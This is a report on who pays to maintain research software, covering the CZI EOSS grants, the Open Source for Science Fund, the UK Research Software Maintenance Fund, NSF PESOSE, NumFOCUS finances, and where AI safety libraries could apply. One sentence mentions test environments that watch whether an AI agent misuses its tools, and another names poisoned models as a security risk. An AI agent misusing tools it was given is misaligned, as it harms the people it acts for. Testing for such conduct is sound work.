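# Who pays to maintain research software, and how far that money reaches AI safety tools

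## What research software maintenance is and why project grants rarely cover it

Research software is the code that people write for their research or rely on to do it. It ranges from a fifty-line script that cleans one dataset to libraries that thousands of laboratories use every day. Much of it is free to download, and much of it began with a grant, a thesis or work in someone's spare time. Operating systems, programming languages, file formats and dependencies (the other programs the code needs in order to run) keep changing, so someone has to keep adjusting the code. Someone also has to fix its errors, check the changes that outsiders send in, release new versions and answer users. This work is called maintenance, and the people with the authority to do it are the software's maintainers. Maintenance continues for as long as anyone uses the software, often well after the project that paid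 for the first version has ended, so the question of who pays for it keeps coming up in materials science, climate modelling and, more recently, AI safety research.

### What counts as research software

A common definition of research software, written by Gruenpeter and colleagues in 2021, covers source code, algorithms, scripts, workflows and executables "created during the research process or for a research purpose" (quoted in *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development*, 2025). *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) adds notebooks and configuration files, and explicitly includes the pipelines that researchers use to train and run AI models. Other definitions are much narrower. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026), for example, excludes both infrastructure, such as programming languages, and helper libraries, such as those for matrix operations.

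This report uses "research software" in the broad sense, which includes helper libraries. More people depend on these libraries than on other research software, and fewer feel responsible for them, so a count without them would miss the worst of the funding problem. A program's status can also change over time. According to *Technology Research Software* (2026), code written for a single research question can later become infrastructure. Figures from different studies still need care because, according to *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026), two studies can both use the term and sample quite different sets of programs.

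AI safety tooling is shared research software for studying AI systems or testing them for safety. An interpretability library, such as TransformerLens, lets a researcher record and alter the numbers inside a language model while it processes text, to find out how it arrives at its output. An evaluation framework, such as Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, provides common code for calling a model, scoring its answers and keeping logs, so that each team does not have to write its own. One framework can run hundreds of benchmarks, each of which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A test environment simulates a setting, such as an office computer with files and an email account, where researchers can watch what an AI agent does when it has tools and a chance to misuse them. All this software goes out of date quickly because it depends on AI models and the programs that load them,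 and both change within months.

### Four kinds of maintenance

Software engineers usually sort maintenance into four kinds. The descriptions below follow *Chapter 5* of SWEBOK, a reference guide to the profession, but the examples are invented.

- Corrective maintenance repairs faults that have already shown up. A statistics package returns the wrong average when a column contains a blank cell, and a maintainer fixes the function.
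- Adaptive maintenance keeps software usable when its surroundings change. A new version of Python drops a command that the package calls, so the maintainer swaps in another.
- Perfective maintenance improves what exists. The maintainer rewrites a slow routine, and an analysis that used to run overnight finishes in ten minutes.
- Preventive maintenance removes faults before they do harm. The maintainer notices that a very large file would crash the program, and adds a check before anyone tries to load one.

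More than 80 percent of software maintenance is work other than fixing bugs, according to studies and surveys cited by SWEBOK. Some of the routine work now takes little effort. *Ten Essential Guidelines for Building High-Quality Research Software* (2025) recommends automatic testing, as well as tools such as Dependabot that help keep dependencies up to date. Somebody still has to decide whether an update is safe to accept and fix whatever it breaks.

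The 80 percent also needs a caveat, because the textbook categories of maintenance are broad. Under the international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 14764, perfective maintenance includes enhancements for users. *Will It Survive?* (2026), which classifies changes to open source code by the words in their descriptions, follows the standard and so counts new features as maintenance, along with documentation.

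### Telling maintenance from new development

If new features count as maintenance, then almost any grant to an existing program is a maintenance grant, and the question of who pays for upkeep disappears. Following the money takes a stricter rule:

- a payment counts as maintenance if it keeps existing functions working for existing users;
- it counts as new development if it adds functions;
- it counts as a new benchmark if it creates a new test.

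Under this rule, perfective work counts as maintenance only when it improves something the software already does, such as by speeding up a routine or clarifying the manual, and not when it adds a new function. Correcting wrong answers in an old benchmark's key is maintenance, while writing two hundred new tasks makes a new benchmark. The classification depends on the work the money pays for, regardless of the grant's title.

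The rule is hard to apply when developers rewrite a library so that it can load new models. Suppose an interpretability library contains separate hand-written code for each of thirty families of language model, and its maintainers get money to replace all of it with one general layer that can load nearly any model. By SWEBOK's definition this looks like adaptive maintenance, because it keeps the library usable as its surroundings change. A researcher who works on current models would probably agree, since a library that only loads models from two years ago no longer meets her needs. But the rewrite also lets the library load models it couldn't load before, which is plainly an added function.

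One test is to count work as maintenance if, without it, a user running the same experiments on the same models, on a computer with current software, would lose something she has now. In the rewrite, getting the thirty old model families to load again after a dependency update is maintenance, and adding support for families that never loaded is new development. If a grant's terms do not separate the two, the grant is best recorded as "mixed".

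This strict reading counts some work, such as supporting new models, as new development, even though an interpretability library would probably lose most of its users in a couple of years without it. Most tools for studying AI models can't survive for long on upkeep alone, as a statistics package can. A funder that pays such a project only to support new models may therefore be doing more to keep it alive than one would expect from calling the work new development.

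### Why users need not pay and why grants run out

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and people who do not pay cannot be excluded. Free software nearly fits this definition, because one more download takes nothing away from other users and an open licence lets anyone use the code, whether or not they pay.

A hypothetical software library costs $40,000 a year to maintain and saves each of 1,000 laboratories $400 worth of work a year. Together the laboratories gain $400,000, ten times the cost, so the maintenance is worth doing. But no laboratory will pay $40,000 to save $400. Even an equal share of $40 is hard to collect, because a laboratory that doesn't pay gets the same software. More generally, if *n* users each gain *b* from maintenance that costs *C*, the maintenance is worthwhile whenever *n* × *b* is greater than *C*, but a user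 acting alone has a reason to fund it only if *b* is greater than *C*.

*Perspectives on Sustainable Computational Science and Engineering* (Kowalski, Almgren and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mismatch in that field, where individual researchers and projects bear the immediate costs of sustainable practice, while many of the benefits come later or go to other people. Dependencies make the mismatch worse by hiding what users rely on. A program that a laboratory chose may call a library the laboratory has never heard of, and *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) notes that the condition of one such library can affect many projects that depend on it. Funders are hardly better placed than users to see this reliance. Invest in Open Infrastructure's *Foreword* (2026) to its annual report on shared research systems describes a common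 assumption among funders, institutions and developers that "someone else is handling the baseline".

The argument implies that there will be too little maintenance, not none, and a good deal of free software does get maintained. Volunteers do some of the work. A company whose products depend on a library may gain more from its upkeep than the whole upkeep costs, so it makes sense for the company to pay even though its competitors benefit too. A project can also charge for some of what it offers. Globus, a service for moving research data, combines open access with paid premium features, according to *2024 NSF CSSI-Cybertraining-SCIPE PI Meeting* (Patra and Thomas, 2025), a report on a meeting of US National Science Foundation software and training grant holders. Charging is easier for a service with user accounts than for a library that people copy onto their own machines.

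Public and charitable funders exist partly to pay for goods like this, but their grants end while the software still needs upkeep. If the imaginary library came out of a three-year grant of $480,000 and laboratories used it for ten more years, maintenance over those ten years would cost $400,000, all of it due after the last grant payment. The applicants could not have itemised this work in their proposal, because corrective and adaptive maintenance responds to faults and outside changes that nobody can list in advance. Gaps in pay also do lasting damage. About half of maintenance effort goes into understanding the code that needs changing, according to SWEBOK, and that understanding is usually lost when the money stops and a developer leaves.

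Funders' preferences also make maintenance hard to fund. In *pymatgen* (2026), a 15-year retrospective, the developers of this Python library for materials science write that maintenance money remains hard to get because grant agencies strongly prefer novel research. University volunteers have done most of the work on the library. *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025) likewise reports a lack of funding beyond a project's lifetime, in a system where academics gain more from publishing new results than from maintaining software. Kowalski and colleagues see a gap between the funding available for new software and that available for large established packages.

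Most of these witnesses write software or want more money for it, so they have an interest in the answer. The preference for novelty also has some justification. *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2026) describes a workshop where academics and industry professionals asked how anyone could fund long-term maintenance when its impact is so diffuse and hard to measure. A review panel can see what a new tool would add much more easily than it can see which breakages maintenance would prevent.

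Some grants do pay for upkeep. The National Science Foundation has added a sustainability track, but the grantees in Patra and Thomas wanted to change the perception that such an award means "end of funding". The Sloan Foundation, a US philanthropy with a programme on open source in science, mainly funds tooling, institutions and incentives rather than individual software projects.

Maintainers have adapted to these preferences by asking for money for new work. Invest in Open Infrastructure's *The 2026 State of Open Infrastructure report* (2026), a blog summary from October of that year, describes providers that raise money for new features to keep their existing services going. These features need maintenance too and often complicate the code, so the next shortfall is larger.

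### What the grant records show

The same organisation, Invest in Open Infrastructure, has tried to measure the imbalance. It does research and consulting on the shared systems behind scholarship, and argues for more investment in them. *Where the money goes* (2026), the funding chapter of its 2026 report, traces $663 million in grants from 47 funders between 2001 and 2026, all with some connection to 94 pieces of open infrastructure. The blog summary gives the split between building and running that infrastructure.

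| What the grants paid for | Amount | Share of all tracked money |
|---|---|---|
| The infrastructure itself | $192 million | 29% |
| – research and development | $105 million | 16% |
| – operations | $64 million | 10% |
| – the remainder | $23 million | 3% |
| Research that depends on the infrastructure | $411 million | 62% |
| Helping others to adopt it | $23 million | 3% |
| Unknown | $37 million | 6% |

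Of the money that reached the infrastructure directly, 55 percent went to building it and 33 percent to running it. The share for running it is larger than maintainers' complaints might suggest, but that money was less than 10 percent of all the money tracked.

These figures depend on how each award was classified. An award counts as "direct" if it funds the infrastructure, "adjacent" if it funds research that depends on it, and "adoption" if it pays someone to deploy it. For the previous edition, Invest in Open Infrastructure's *The state of open infrastructure grant funding*, staff categorised awards from their titles and descriptions, which the organisation conceded were "sparse at best". The 2026 edition relies on a classifier for the adjacent figure, with an F1 score of about 0.93. (F1 combines how often the classifier's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds; 1 is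 perfect.) The organisation advises readers to treat the resulting ratios as a direction and not as precise sizes. The earlier edition put operations at 20 percent of direct funding, but the rise to 33 percent is not evidence that funders have changed their habits, because the two editions used different samples and sorting methods.

Operations also differ from maintenance. The current standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2022), excludes the operation of software, such as backup, recovery and system administration. Some of the $64 million will have gone to that kind of work, while some of the $105 million for research and development probably paid for upkeep that applicants had presented as new features. The $64 million could therefore overstate or understate maintenance spending, and the totals don't show which.

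The sample's makeup matters more for readers interested in code libraries, because it consists of scholarly infrastructure. It includes arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication; the Open Science Framework, where they store and share project materials; and Creative Commons, which produces copyright licences. A few entries are closer to what people usually mean by research software, such as rOpenSci, a community that maintains packages for the R programming language. In the previous edition, rOpenSci had received about $4.6 million in three direct awards, compared with $26.4 million for Europe PMC, an archive of life-science papers.

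Grants are only one source of income for platforms of this kind. The previous edition reported $10.3 million in direct grants to arXiv from 2001 to 2024, and operating costs of $2.3 million to $3.4 million a year in 2023 and 2024. At that rate, the grants would cover three to four and a half years of operation. Platforms can fill some of the gap with membership fees from universities, but Invest in Open Infrastructure says universities have lately been cutting memberships of $5,000 or $10,000. A code library that anyone can install with one command seldom has members to bill, so it has less to fall back on than arXiv does when its grant ends.

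## Competitive grants from science foundations and research councils

Maintainers of code libraries can still apply for grants, and since 2019 a few funders have run competitions for existing software. The largest was Essential Open Source Software for Science (EOSS), run by the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), the philanthropy of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg. Britain has since set up a fund with "maintenance" in its name, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds the organisations that look after open source software. All of these grants last for a fixed term, so recipients have to plan for the funding to end.

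### One grant from call to final report

The sixth and last EOSS call, in 2023, is a useful example because the funders published nearly every step. The rules below come from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Essential Open Source Software for Science (Cycle 6)*, a joint call with the British health research charity Wellcome and the Kavli Foundation, a US science funder.

Only organisations could apply, so a library that wasn't a legal entity needed a university, a company or a fiscal sponsor such as NumFOCUS to receive the money. Applicants could come from any country that US sanctions rules allowed. The funders warned that applications were unlikely to succeed if the software was hardly known beyond its creator, or if it was popular but little used in biomedicine.

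Applicants first had to submit a letter of intent by 17 October 2023. It contained a 500-word summary of the work, up to 250 words on its value to biomedical researchers, and another 250 comparing the software with other tools those researchers used. It did not need a detailed budget. The funders planned to invite selected teams on 2 November to submit a full application by 5 December. The full application had to include milestones, deliverables, a budget, named staff, the project's other recent funding, and how the team proposed to measure its own progress.

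Outside experts then reviewed the applications, and the funders' staff made the final decisions. Reviewers asked whether the budget matched the plan and how the team would keep the work going after the grant ended. They could judge use by the number of users, its recent growth, and citations in scientific papers, and the project's health by how often developers changed the code, how many outsiders contributed, and how long maintainers took to deal with proposed changes. These measures probably favour busy projects, because a small library that works well and rarely changes can look abandoned on the numbers alone.

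Decisions were due in March 2024 at the earliest, and funding was to start on 1 June, seven and a half months after the letter of intent. A maintainer whose salary ran out in autumn 2023 would have needed other funding until June.

Teams could ask for $100,000 to $400,000 over two years. That sum included overheads, which could not exceed 15 percent of direct costs, so the largest grant left at least $348,000 for the work itself, or $174,000 a year. The money could pay for developers, technical writers, community managers, events, cloud computing and automated testing. Grantees had to report once a year, and the funders planned to track each project's growth through its code repository and download figures.

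The payments ended after two years, but grantees could compete again, and the funders encouraged teams from all five earlier cycles to do so. Some won several grants, according to the award list in the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Essential Open Source Software for Science*. DeepLabCut, which tracks the movements of animals in video, won grants in cycles 1, 3 and 4, plus one for diversity and inclusion. The data library pandas won in cycles 1 and 4. But each new application needed a new plan and could be refused, which makes it hard to offer a maintainer a permanent job.

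### Six cycles of Essential Open Source Software for Science

EOSS began in 2019, when the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) invited applications for one-year grants. CZI gave $5 million to more than 40 tools in the first round. Two smaller rounds followed in 2020, with $3.8 million for 23 grants in May (CZI, 2020) and $3 million for 17 grants in November (CZI, *CZI Awards $4.7 Million for Open Source Software and Organizations*, 2020).

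The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *EOSS 4 Combined RFA Packet* (2021) lengthened the grants to two years for the fourth cycle and introduced a letter of intent. In August 2021 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (2021) announced 35 of these grants, along with $4.9 million for 14 earlier grantees to make their contributor communities more diverse. The programme's total rose from $11.8 million to just over $28 million. Without the diversity funding, that increase leaves roughly $11 million for the 35 main grants, or about $325,000 each, compared with an average of $170,000 in 2020. If the 2020 grants ran for one year, like the first ones, maintainers gained a second year of funding at about the same amount per year.

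Over its six cycles, EOSS put $58 million into more than 230 software projects, an average of about $250,000 per project, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Open Source for Science Fund Launches to Power AI-Driven Discovery* (2026). The average per grant is higher because one grant could cover several projects. In *Five years of supporting open source software*, Strasser and Hertweck (2024) counted 195 funded proposals, 233 projects and $53 million, or about $272,000 per grant. The later figure of $58 million may be higher because it includes money from the co-funders. Over two years, $272,000 is $136,000 a year, perhaps enough to pay one experienced developer in the United States.

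Under the strict rule for separating maintenance from new development, EOSS paid for both. A cycle 4 grant to pandas for "continued maintenance and community building efforts" was mostly maintenance. So was a cycle 1 grant to maintain BWA and make it faster and more robust. BWA matches stretches of DNA to a reference genome. A cycle 2 grant to add biomechanical analysis to ITK-SNAP, a program for medical images, was new development. DeepLabCut's grants were mixed, covering both maintenance and new extensions. CZI's short descriptions do not divide the money between the two, so they don't show how much of the $58 million went to maintenance.

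The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Insights and Impact From Five Cycles of Essential Open Source Software* reports that maintainers of mature projects typically felt able to handle the technical work. They were more interested in help with project management, finding contributors and keeping the project going.

The programme ended in its original form after the sixth cycle, and its team then built a successor at Renaissance Philanthropy, a US nonprofit that runs funds for other donors. In its announcement, Renaissance Philanthropy does not explain why CZI stopped running the programme itself, but argues that funders who pool their money can avoid duplicated effort and work at a scale none could reach alone. The sixth cycle was already a step towards this, with three funders choosing from the same applications. Chan and Zuckerberg's money still supports the work through Biohub, the biomedical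 research organisation they founded, which is one of the new fund's two main donors.

The handover from EOSS to the new fund still left a gap. EOSS grants that started on 1 June 2024 ran out at the end of May 2026, but full proposals to the new fund were not due until 21 July, according to the *Funding Opportunities Archive* kept by CURIOSS, a network of university open source offices. A team that depended on EOSS would have needed other funding for at least several months.

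### The Open Source for Science Fund

Renaissance Philanthropy launched the Open Source for Science Fund, the successor to EOSS, on 4 May 2026 with $20 million from Biohub and Wellcome. The organization hopes to add money from other philanthropies, governments and companies. Without that money, the fund will be much smaller than EOSS was.

The first call has two tracks, both with grants of up to two years. Track 1 offers up to $250,000 for tools that serve a particular field and already have users in the life sciences. Track 2 offers up to $1 million for libraries that many other tools depend on, or for joint work across a group of related tools. The old EOSS maximum was $400,000, so the limit has risen for foundational libraries but fallen for specialised tools, from $200,000 to $125,000 a year. This change makes sense if the worst shortages are in foundational libraries.

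The fund is focusing initially on the life sciences, with particular emphasis on what it calls AI readiness. Research Connect's grants directory entry, *Open Source for the Life Sciences (OS4LS)*, lists priorities including preparing scientific data for training models, building connections that let AI agents use a tool, and making software run faster on specialised chips.

This emphasis moves the money somewhat away from maintenance. Maintenance was first in EOSS's list of purposes, while the new call is for proposals that remove a technical bottleneck or deliver an important new capability. Making code faster still counts as maintenance, but connecting a tool to AI agents is new development. A team that only wants to fix bugs, answer users and publish releases for two more years probably has a weaker case than it had under EOSS, although Track 1 also accepts plans to solve problems in a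 tool's community.

Renaissance Philanthropy does not appear to have announced any awards by early December 2026, so it is too early to say how reviewers treat proposals for maintenance alone.

### The UK's Research Software Maintenance Fund

Britain's Research Software Maintenance Fund is smaller but more explicit about its purpose. The Software Sustainability Institute, a national centre now listed on the fund's page as the Institute for Research Software, runs it with money from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder. The fund's two rounds had a total budget of £5.8 million. The institute's *RSMF Round 1 Projects* reports that the first round gave just under £3 million to 13 projects, four of which received about £400,000 to £500,000 over two years. The second round offered only grants of up to £150,000 for up to 12 months.

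Aragon and Chue Hong (2026), in *Research Software Maintenance Fund awards funding to 19 projects in Round 2*, report 229 expressions of interest in the second round, 61 invitations to submit a full application and 19 awards. About one applicant in twelve got money, even though extra funds from UKRI had nearly doubled the number of awards from the ten or so that the institute first expected. Aragon (2026), in *Announcing the 19 projects funded through the Research Software Maintenance Fund*, puts the total at about £2.73 million. The mean award was about £144,000, so most winners must have received close to the maximum.

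Applicants did much of the first-stage reviewing. Each had to assess about seven other proposals, and anyone who failed to do so was out of the competition. Chue Hong, Aragon and Roubickova (2026) describe two precautions in *Research Software Maintenance Fund*. Applicants reviewed proposals from their own research area but from a different group, so that they could not mark down their direct rivals, and they could answer reviews of their own proposal. If everyone took part, 229 applicants wrote about 1,600 reviews. That is a lot of unpaid work for a programme meant to relieve overworked maintainers, and most of the people who did it received no funding.

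Round 2 of the Software Sustainability Institute's *Research Software Maintenance Fund* has eligibility rules similar to those of EOSS, but the software must have a role in research carried out in the UK rather than in biomedical research. It must also have stable releases and users beyond its developers' own collaborators, and a UK research organisation must lead the project. The fund covers 80 percent of the full cost, so a university that receives £150,000 has to find another £37,500.

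Grantees face closer supervision than under EOSS. The Software Sustainability Institute's *Research Software Maintenance Fund (RSMF)* (2025), which sets out the terms for round 1, requires them to report every quarter and submit a final report within a month of finishing, including their plans for the software after the grant. The institute holds back the last payment until it has approved that report, and can end a grant early if progress is too slow. According to the round 2 call, the money is not meant as "a continuing source of funding once the grant finishes".

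A year is short for this kind of work. At least four of the 19 teams still had staff to recruit when the institute published their plans. A new developer could spend much of a 12-month contract learning the code and then leave.

Despite its name, the fund also pays teams to port software to new systems, restructure it or rewrite it, provided that it already has users. The table shows the strict rule applied to eight of the 19 projects, based on their descriptions in the Software Sustainability Institute's *RSMF Round 2 Projects*.

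| Project | Main work | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| MDAnalysis (molecular simulation data) | Maintain releases and dependencies, improve tests, train maintainers | Maintenance |
| GeoMUSES (maps and spatial data) | Finish replacing an abandoned package with its successor | Maintenance |
| ODM (infectious-disease models) | Merge overlapping components, expand tests and documentation | Maintenance |
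| gVirtualXray (simulated X-rays) | Port from OpenGL to Vulkan, a newer graphics interface | Mostly maintenance |
| depthmapX (layouts of buildings and cities) | Move to a current interface toolkit; add file formats and Python access | Mixed |
| Peripleo (historical maps) | Rebuild as a browser application that needs no coding | Mostly new development |
| Xcompact3D (fluid dynamics) | Complete a new solver for graphics chips | New development |
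| Apollo (models of human choice) | Add a Python interface to software written in R | New development |

The gVirtualXray port is the hardest to classify. OpenGL still works on many computers, so a user who runs the same simulation today does not need the port. But graphics systems eventually drop old interfaces, and moving before that happens is preventive maintenance. The port should also make the software faster and let it run on more hardware. Peripleo's rebuild is easier to classify, because its main purpose is to make mapmaking possible for people who could not do it before.

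The fund may still have spent its money well. Xcompact3D's users will need software that runs on the next generation of supercomputers, and refusing to pay for the new solver could end the project. But the figure of "£5.8 million for maintenance" overstates how much Britain spent on keeping existing functions working.

### NSF money for the organisations around software

The US National Science Foundation takes a different approach and pays for the organisation that looks after a piece of software. NSF's *Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems (PESOSE)*, its current call, offers $40 million for 40 to 60 awards. An ecosystem here means an open source product together with the people who develop and use it and an organisation that coordinates them. The programme has three tracks:

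- Track 1 pays up to $300,000 for a year of planning such an organisation, with about 30 awards.
- Track 2 pays up to $1.5 million over two years to set one up or expand it, with about 10 awards.
- Track 3 pays up to $1.5 million over two years to make an existing ecosystem safer and more secure, also with about 10 awards.

Routine maintenance mostly does not qualify for these grants. NSF says Track 1 supports planning, not product development. The previous programme, POSE, was stricter. According to NSF's *FAQ*, grantees could not use any of the money to pay developers for work on the core product. NSF expected to create self-sustaining organisations, which would then attract the contributors and income to maintain the code.

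Track 2 of the new programme can fund some maintenance. Proposals must cover how the project will test changes, release versions and patch security holes, and a testing system that catches broken releases is a form of maintenance. Track 3 goes further by funding corrective and preventive maintenance, such as fixing vulnerabilities and strengthening old code, but only for faults that affect safety, security or privacy. NSF announced that a similar earlier programme, Safe-OSE, gave its first eight teams up to $1.5 million each. None of the three tracks would be a good fit for a maintainer who wants two years' salary to fix ordinary bugs and answer questions.

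NSF's theory is reasonable for software that companies rely on, because a good organisation can turn some of those companies into sponsors. It is less convincing for a library used mostly by graduate students, who may contribute code for a while but have no budget and eventually graduate. Such a library can finish a PESOSE grant with a governing board and a roadmap but still have nobody paid to review changes.

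NSF has another programme, Cyberinfrastructure for Sustained Scientific Innovation, that does support work on the software itself, including efforts to make it more robust.

### Where an AI safety library could apply

Most AI safety libraries face an obstacle in these programmes because of the field they serve or the country they come from, although none of the programmes excludes AI safety software by name.

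Most AI safety tools would have been ineligible for CZI's EOSS grants. The program's sixth call excluded software that "primarily serves domains outside biomedical science without strong evidence of adoption in biomedicine". CZI did fund machine learning software used in biomedical research, including DeepLabCut and scvi-tools, which applies probabilistic models to data from single cells. It also funded Pyro, a library for probabilistic AI models, to support single-cell research. None of the first 60 awards on CZI's alphabetical list of 195 went to an AI safety tool, which is consistent with the eligibility rule.

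The Open Source for Science Fund accepts organisations of almost any kind from anywhere in the world, but "Grants are not made to individuals, only to organizations" (call quoted in Research Software Community of Practice at Kent, *Open Source for Science Fund*, 2026). An interpretability library could apply through a university or a fiscal sponsor. It would also need users in the life sciences, which rules out a library used only to study chatbots. Biologists who train language models on protein sequences might want to know what those models have learned, and a library with a record of helping them do so could make a case under Track 2.

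The UK fund is the best match on paper. It supports all research fields, and international users count in a project's favour as long as some users are in the UK. An interpretability library would need a UK university to lead the application. The evaluation framework Inspect would face more restrictions because its developer, the UK AI Security Institute, is part of a government department. Government bodies can join a project but cannot lead it, and the fund does not pay their salaries. The 32 winners so far include two machine-learning tools, DeepSensor for environmental data and DeLTA for microscope images, but no AI safety tool. Perhaps no safety team applied, but the Institute for Research Software does not name unsuccessful applicants, so it is unclear. Teams that missed both rounds may not get another chance, because the institute's *Research Software Maintenance Fund* lists the fund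 as closed, with no further round announced.

PESOSE is open to AI projects in principle. NSF lists machine learning models among the open source products it could cover, and poisoned models among the risks that Track 3 could address. But applicants must be US organisations, and companies and nonprofits must also be under majority US ownership and control. The UK AI Security Institute therefore could not apply on behalf of Inspect, nor could it receive any of the money as a foreign partner. A US university or nonprofit with an interpretability library could apply if it has letters from at least three users or contributors outside its own team. The next deadline is 2 March 2027. There are probably no PESOSE awards to AI tools yet. The first deadline was in September 2026, and if NSF takes the six to eight months it took under POSE, those applicants should get answers between March and May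 2027.

Smaller funds differ in how they treat AI. CURIOSS's *Funding Opportunities* lists Restack, a European programme with grants of €5,000 to €50,000, which excludes AI projects unless they already have more than a million active users, far more than any interpretability library is likely to have. It also lists the new Research Software Catalyst Fund, which plans grants of up to $50,000 for projects of three to six months and accepts individuals from any country, even without an institutional affiliation. The grants are meant for work on the use of generative AI in research software, such as AI agents that sort bug reports and update dependencies. A safety library's maintainers could apply to build such an agent and use it on their own code, but the grant would pay for building the agent, not for the hours they spend checking its work.

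## NumFOCUS and other fiscal sponsors

Most science funders pay only organisations, but a typical open source project is a code repository, a discussion forum and a few people with different employers. It has no legal existence, so it can't sign a grant agreement, open a bank account or hire anyone. A maintainer could accept the money personally if the funder allowed it, but would then be liable for the tax and for everything promised in the grant. The maintainers could also set up a nonprofit, but a board, accounts and yearly tax returns are a lot of administration for a grant that may not cover one salary.

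A fiscal sponsor is a nonprofit that uses its existing bank account, contracts and bookkeepers to receive and administer money for many projects, usually for a percentage fee. A project still has to find a donor, because sponsorship is not itself a source of funding, as the US nonprofit Simply Secure points out in its guide to the subject.

Under comprehensive sponsorship, the project becomes part of the sponsor, which signs its contracts and takes on its legal responsibilities. Under a lighter arrangement, the project stays separate and handles its own taxes, while the sponsor receives grants and passes them on. Educopia, a US sponsor, charges 15 percent of revenue for comprehensive sponsorship and 10 percent for the lighter version, for projects that join after June 2026. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement* sets a 10 percent fee for most projects, and the organisation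 says this generally doesn't cover all its work for them.

### From the donor to the maintainer

NumFOCUS is a US nonprofit that sponsors scientific software libraries. According to a guide it has posted in preview form, a library's maintainers plan the work for a foundation grant, but NumFOCUS has to submit the application. It asks for at least two weeks to check the materials and the budget.

The budget includes NumFOCUS's fee, which is 15 percent of direct costs. If the foundation's $100,000 has to cover the fee as well, direct costs can be at most $86,957 ($100,000 ÷ 1.15), and the fee is the remaining $13,043, about 13 percent of the total. NumFOCUS then signs the grant agreement, receives the money, tracks it for the project and takes on the liability for carrying out the grant.

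To pay a maintainer, the project's lead requests a contract, which takes one to three weeks to complete. The maintainer signs it with NumFOCUS because the projects "are not legal entities", according to the NumFOCUS finance page. NumFOCUS can also hire project staff for the length of a grant, but contractors are more common. Contractors get no benefits, and NumFOCUS withholds no tax from their pay. They send in invoices, which NumFOCUS pays after the project lead approves them. If a contractor's contract has expired, NumFOCUS rejects the invoice until there is a new contract.

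Under the contract, NumFOCUS also doesn't have to pay if the project's account is empty. NumFOCUS says contractors needn't worry about this, because it signs a contract only when the project has guaranteed funding for the full contract.

During the grant, NumFOCUS tries to send the project a quarterly comparison of spending with the budget. The project lead writes a report on the work, and NumFOCUS submits it to the foundation along with the financial report. Projects will probably need the funder's approval to change any budget category by more than 10 percent, which is awkward because maintenance work is unpredictable.

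### Sponsored and affiliated projects

NumFOCUS started in Texas in 2012 and reported $4,690 in revenue that year, according to Siviq's *Numfocus Inc*, a copy of NumFOCUS's tax data. Its revenue peaked at $9.3 million in 2022. In 2024 it had 25 employees and reported 383 volunteers.

NumFOCUS supports both sponsored and affiliated projects. Sponsored projects usually become part of NumFOCUS and get help with contracts, trademarks, taxes and grants. Affiliated projects stay legally separate and get publicity, contacts and the right to apply for small grants, but NumFOCUS does not handle their money or take legal responsibility for them.

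Sponsorship has stricter entry conditions. A project needs an open licence, a code of conduct, a public roadmap and published rules for who makes decisions. Code for Science & Society, another fiscal sponsor, says NumFOCUS also wants three to five people to sign the sponsorship agreement. The leaders can't all come from a single institution, which would exclude an interpretability library run by one laboratory. A library with leaders at several universities could probably qualify as scientific software, but in October 2026 NumFOCUS was not considering new projects while it updated its financial and administrative systems.

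### Money raised and money passed through

NumFOCUS's 2024 tax return, the latest with public figures, gives its income as follows.

| Source of income | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Government grants | $516,324 | 6% |
| Other grants and donations | $3,969,066 | 47% |
| Payments for services | $3,642,367 | 43% |
| Investments | $247,414 | 3% |
| Other | $1,055 | under 1% |
| Total | $8,376,226 | 100% |

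Conferences probably account for much of the service income, since NumFOCUS sells tickets and sponsorships and spent $2.1 million on conferences and meetings that year. Its largest expense was $3.6 million in fees for "development and maintenance", about a third of the $11.1 million it spent. At $150,000 per developer, that would pay for 24 people. The return combines development and maintenance on one line, so it does not show how much went to keeping existing functions working.

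The total also makes NumFOCUS look richer than it is. If a foundation gives $300,000 to one sponsored library, the whole sum counts as NumFOCUS's income, but NumFOCUS can spend only the fee on itself. It has more freedom with general donations, corporate sponsorship and any surplus from events. The return does not separate this freer income from money meant for sponsored projects. According to NumFOCUS's board minutes of *18 June 2025*, the board heard that most of the organisation's money was restricted to particular purposes. At the end of 2024, donors had restricted $5.1 million of its $5.7 million in net assets.

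Grantable's *NumFOCUS INC*, which compiles US tax filings, lists $13.5 million in grants to NumFOCUS from 2019 to 2024, including $11.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That foundation holds money for donors who choose where it goes, and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative has paid science grants through it, so a good part of the $11.5 million was probably for projects that won Essential Open Source Software for Science grants. If NumFOCUS took its usual fee on the whole amount, it earned about $1.5 million over five years, and the end of the Essential Open Source Software for Science programme would hurt its budget as well as the projects'.

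### Deficits and administrative problems

NumFOCUS had a surplus of $3.5 million in 2022, then a deficit of about $2.7 million in each of 2023 and 2024. Nonprofits that use accrual accounting, as NumFOCUS does, often record a multi-year grant as income when the funder commits to it, and record the spending later. Some of the deficits may therefore just be projects spending earlier grants on schedule.

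Its reserves are more worrying. Net assets without donor restrictions fell from $5.9 million to $539,410 during 2024, enough for about three months of payroll. Restricted assets rose by $2.6 million in the same year, so NumFOCUS may have reclassified money it already held for projects. In that case, it never had $5.9 million to spend freely, and its position had been weak for longer than the earlier returns suggested.

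NumFOCUS's own account was positive at first. Its board minutes of *4 June 2025* describe a "very clean audit" with no evidence of fraud or theft. They do not give the year the audit covered, and on its 2024 tax return NumFOCUS answered "no" to the question about audited accounts. The audit may have been for 2023, or the answer on the tax return may be a mistake.

By December an internal review had found that staff handled the same tasks inconsistently, tended to agree to whatever projects asked for, and did much of the administration by hand, according to NumFOCUS's minutes of *10 December 2025*. The minutes of *17 December 2025* record "numerous gaps" in policies and procedures. These findings are consistent with the clean audit, because accounts can be accurate even when the procedures behind them are disorganized.

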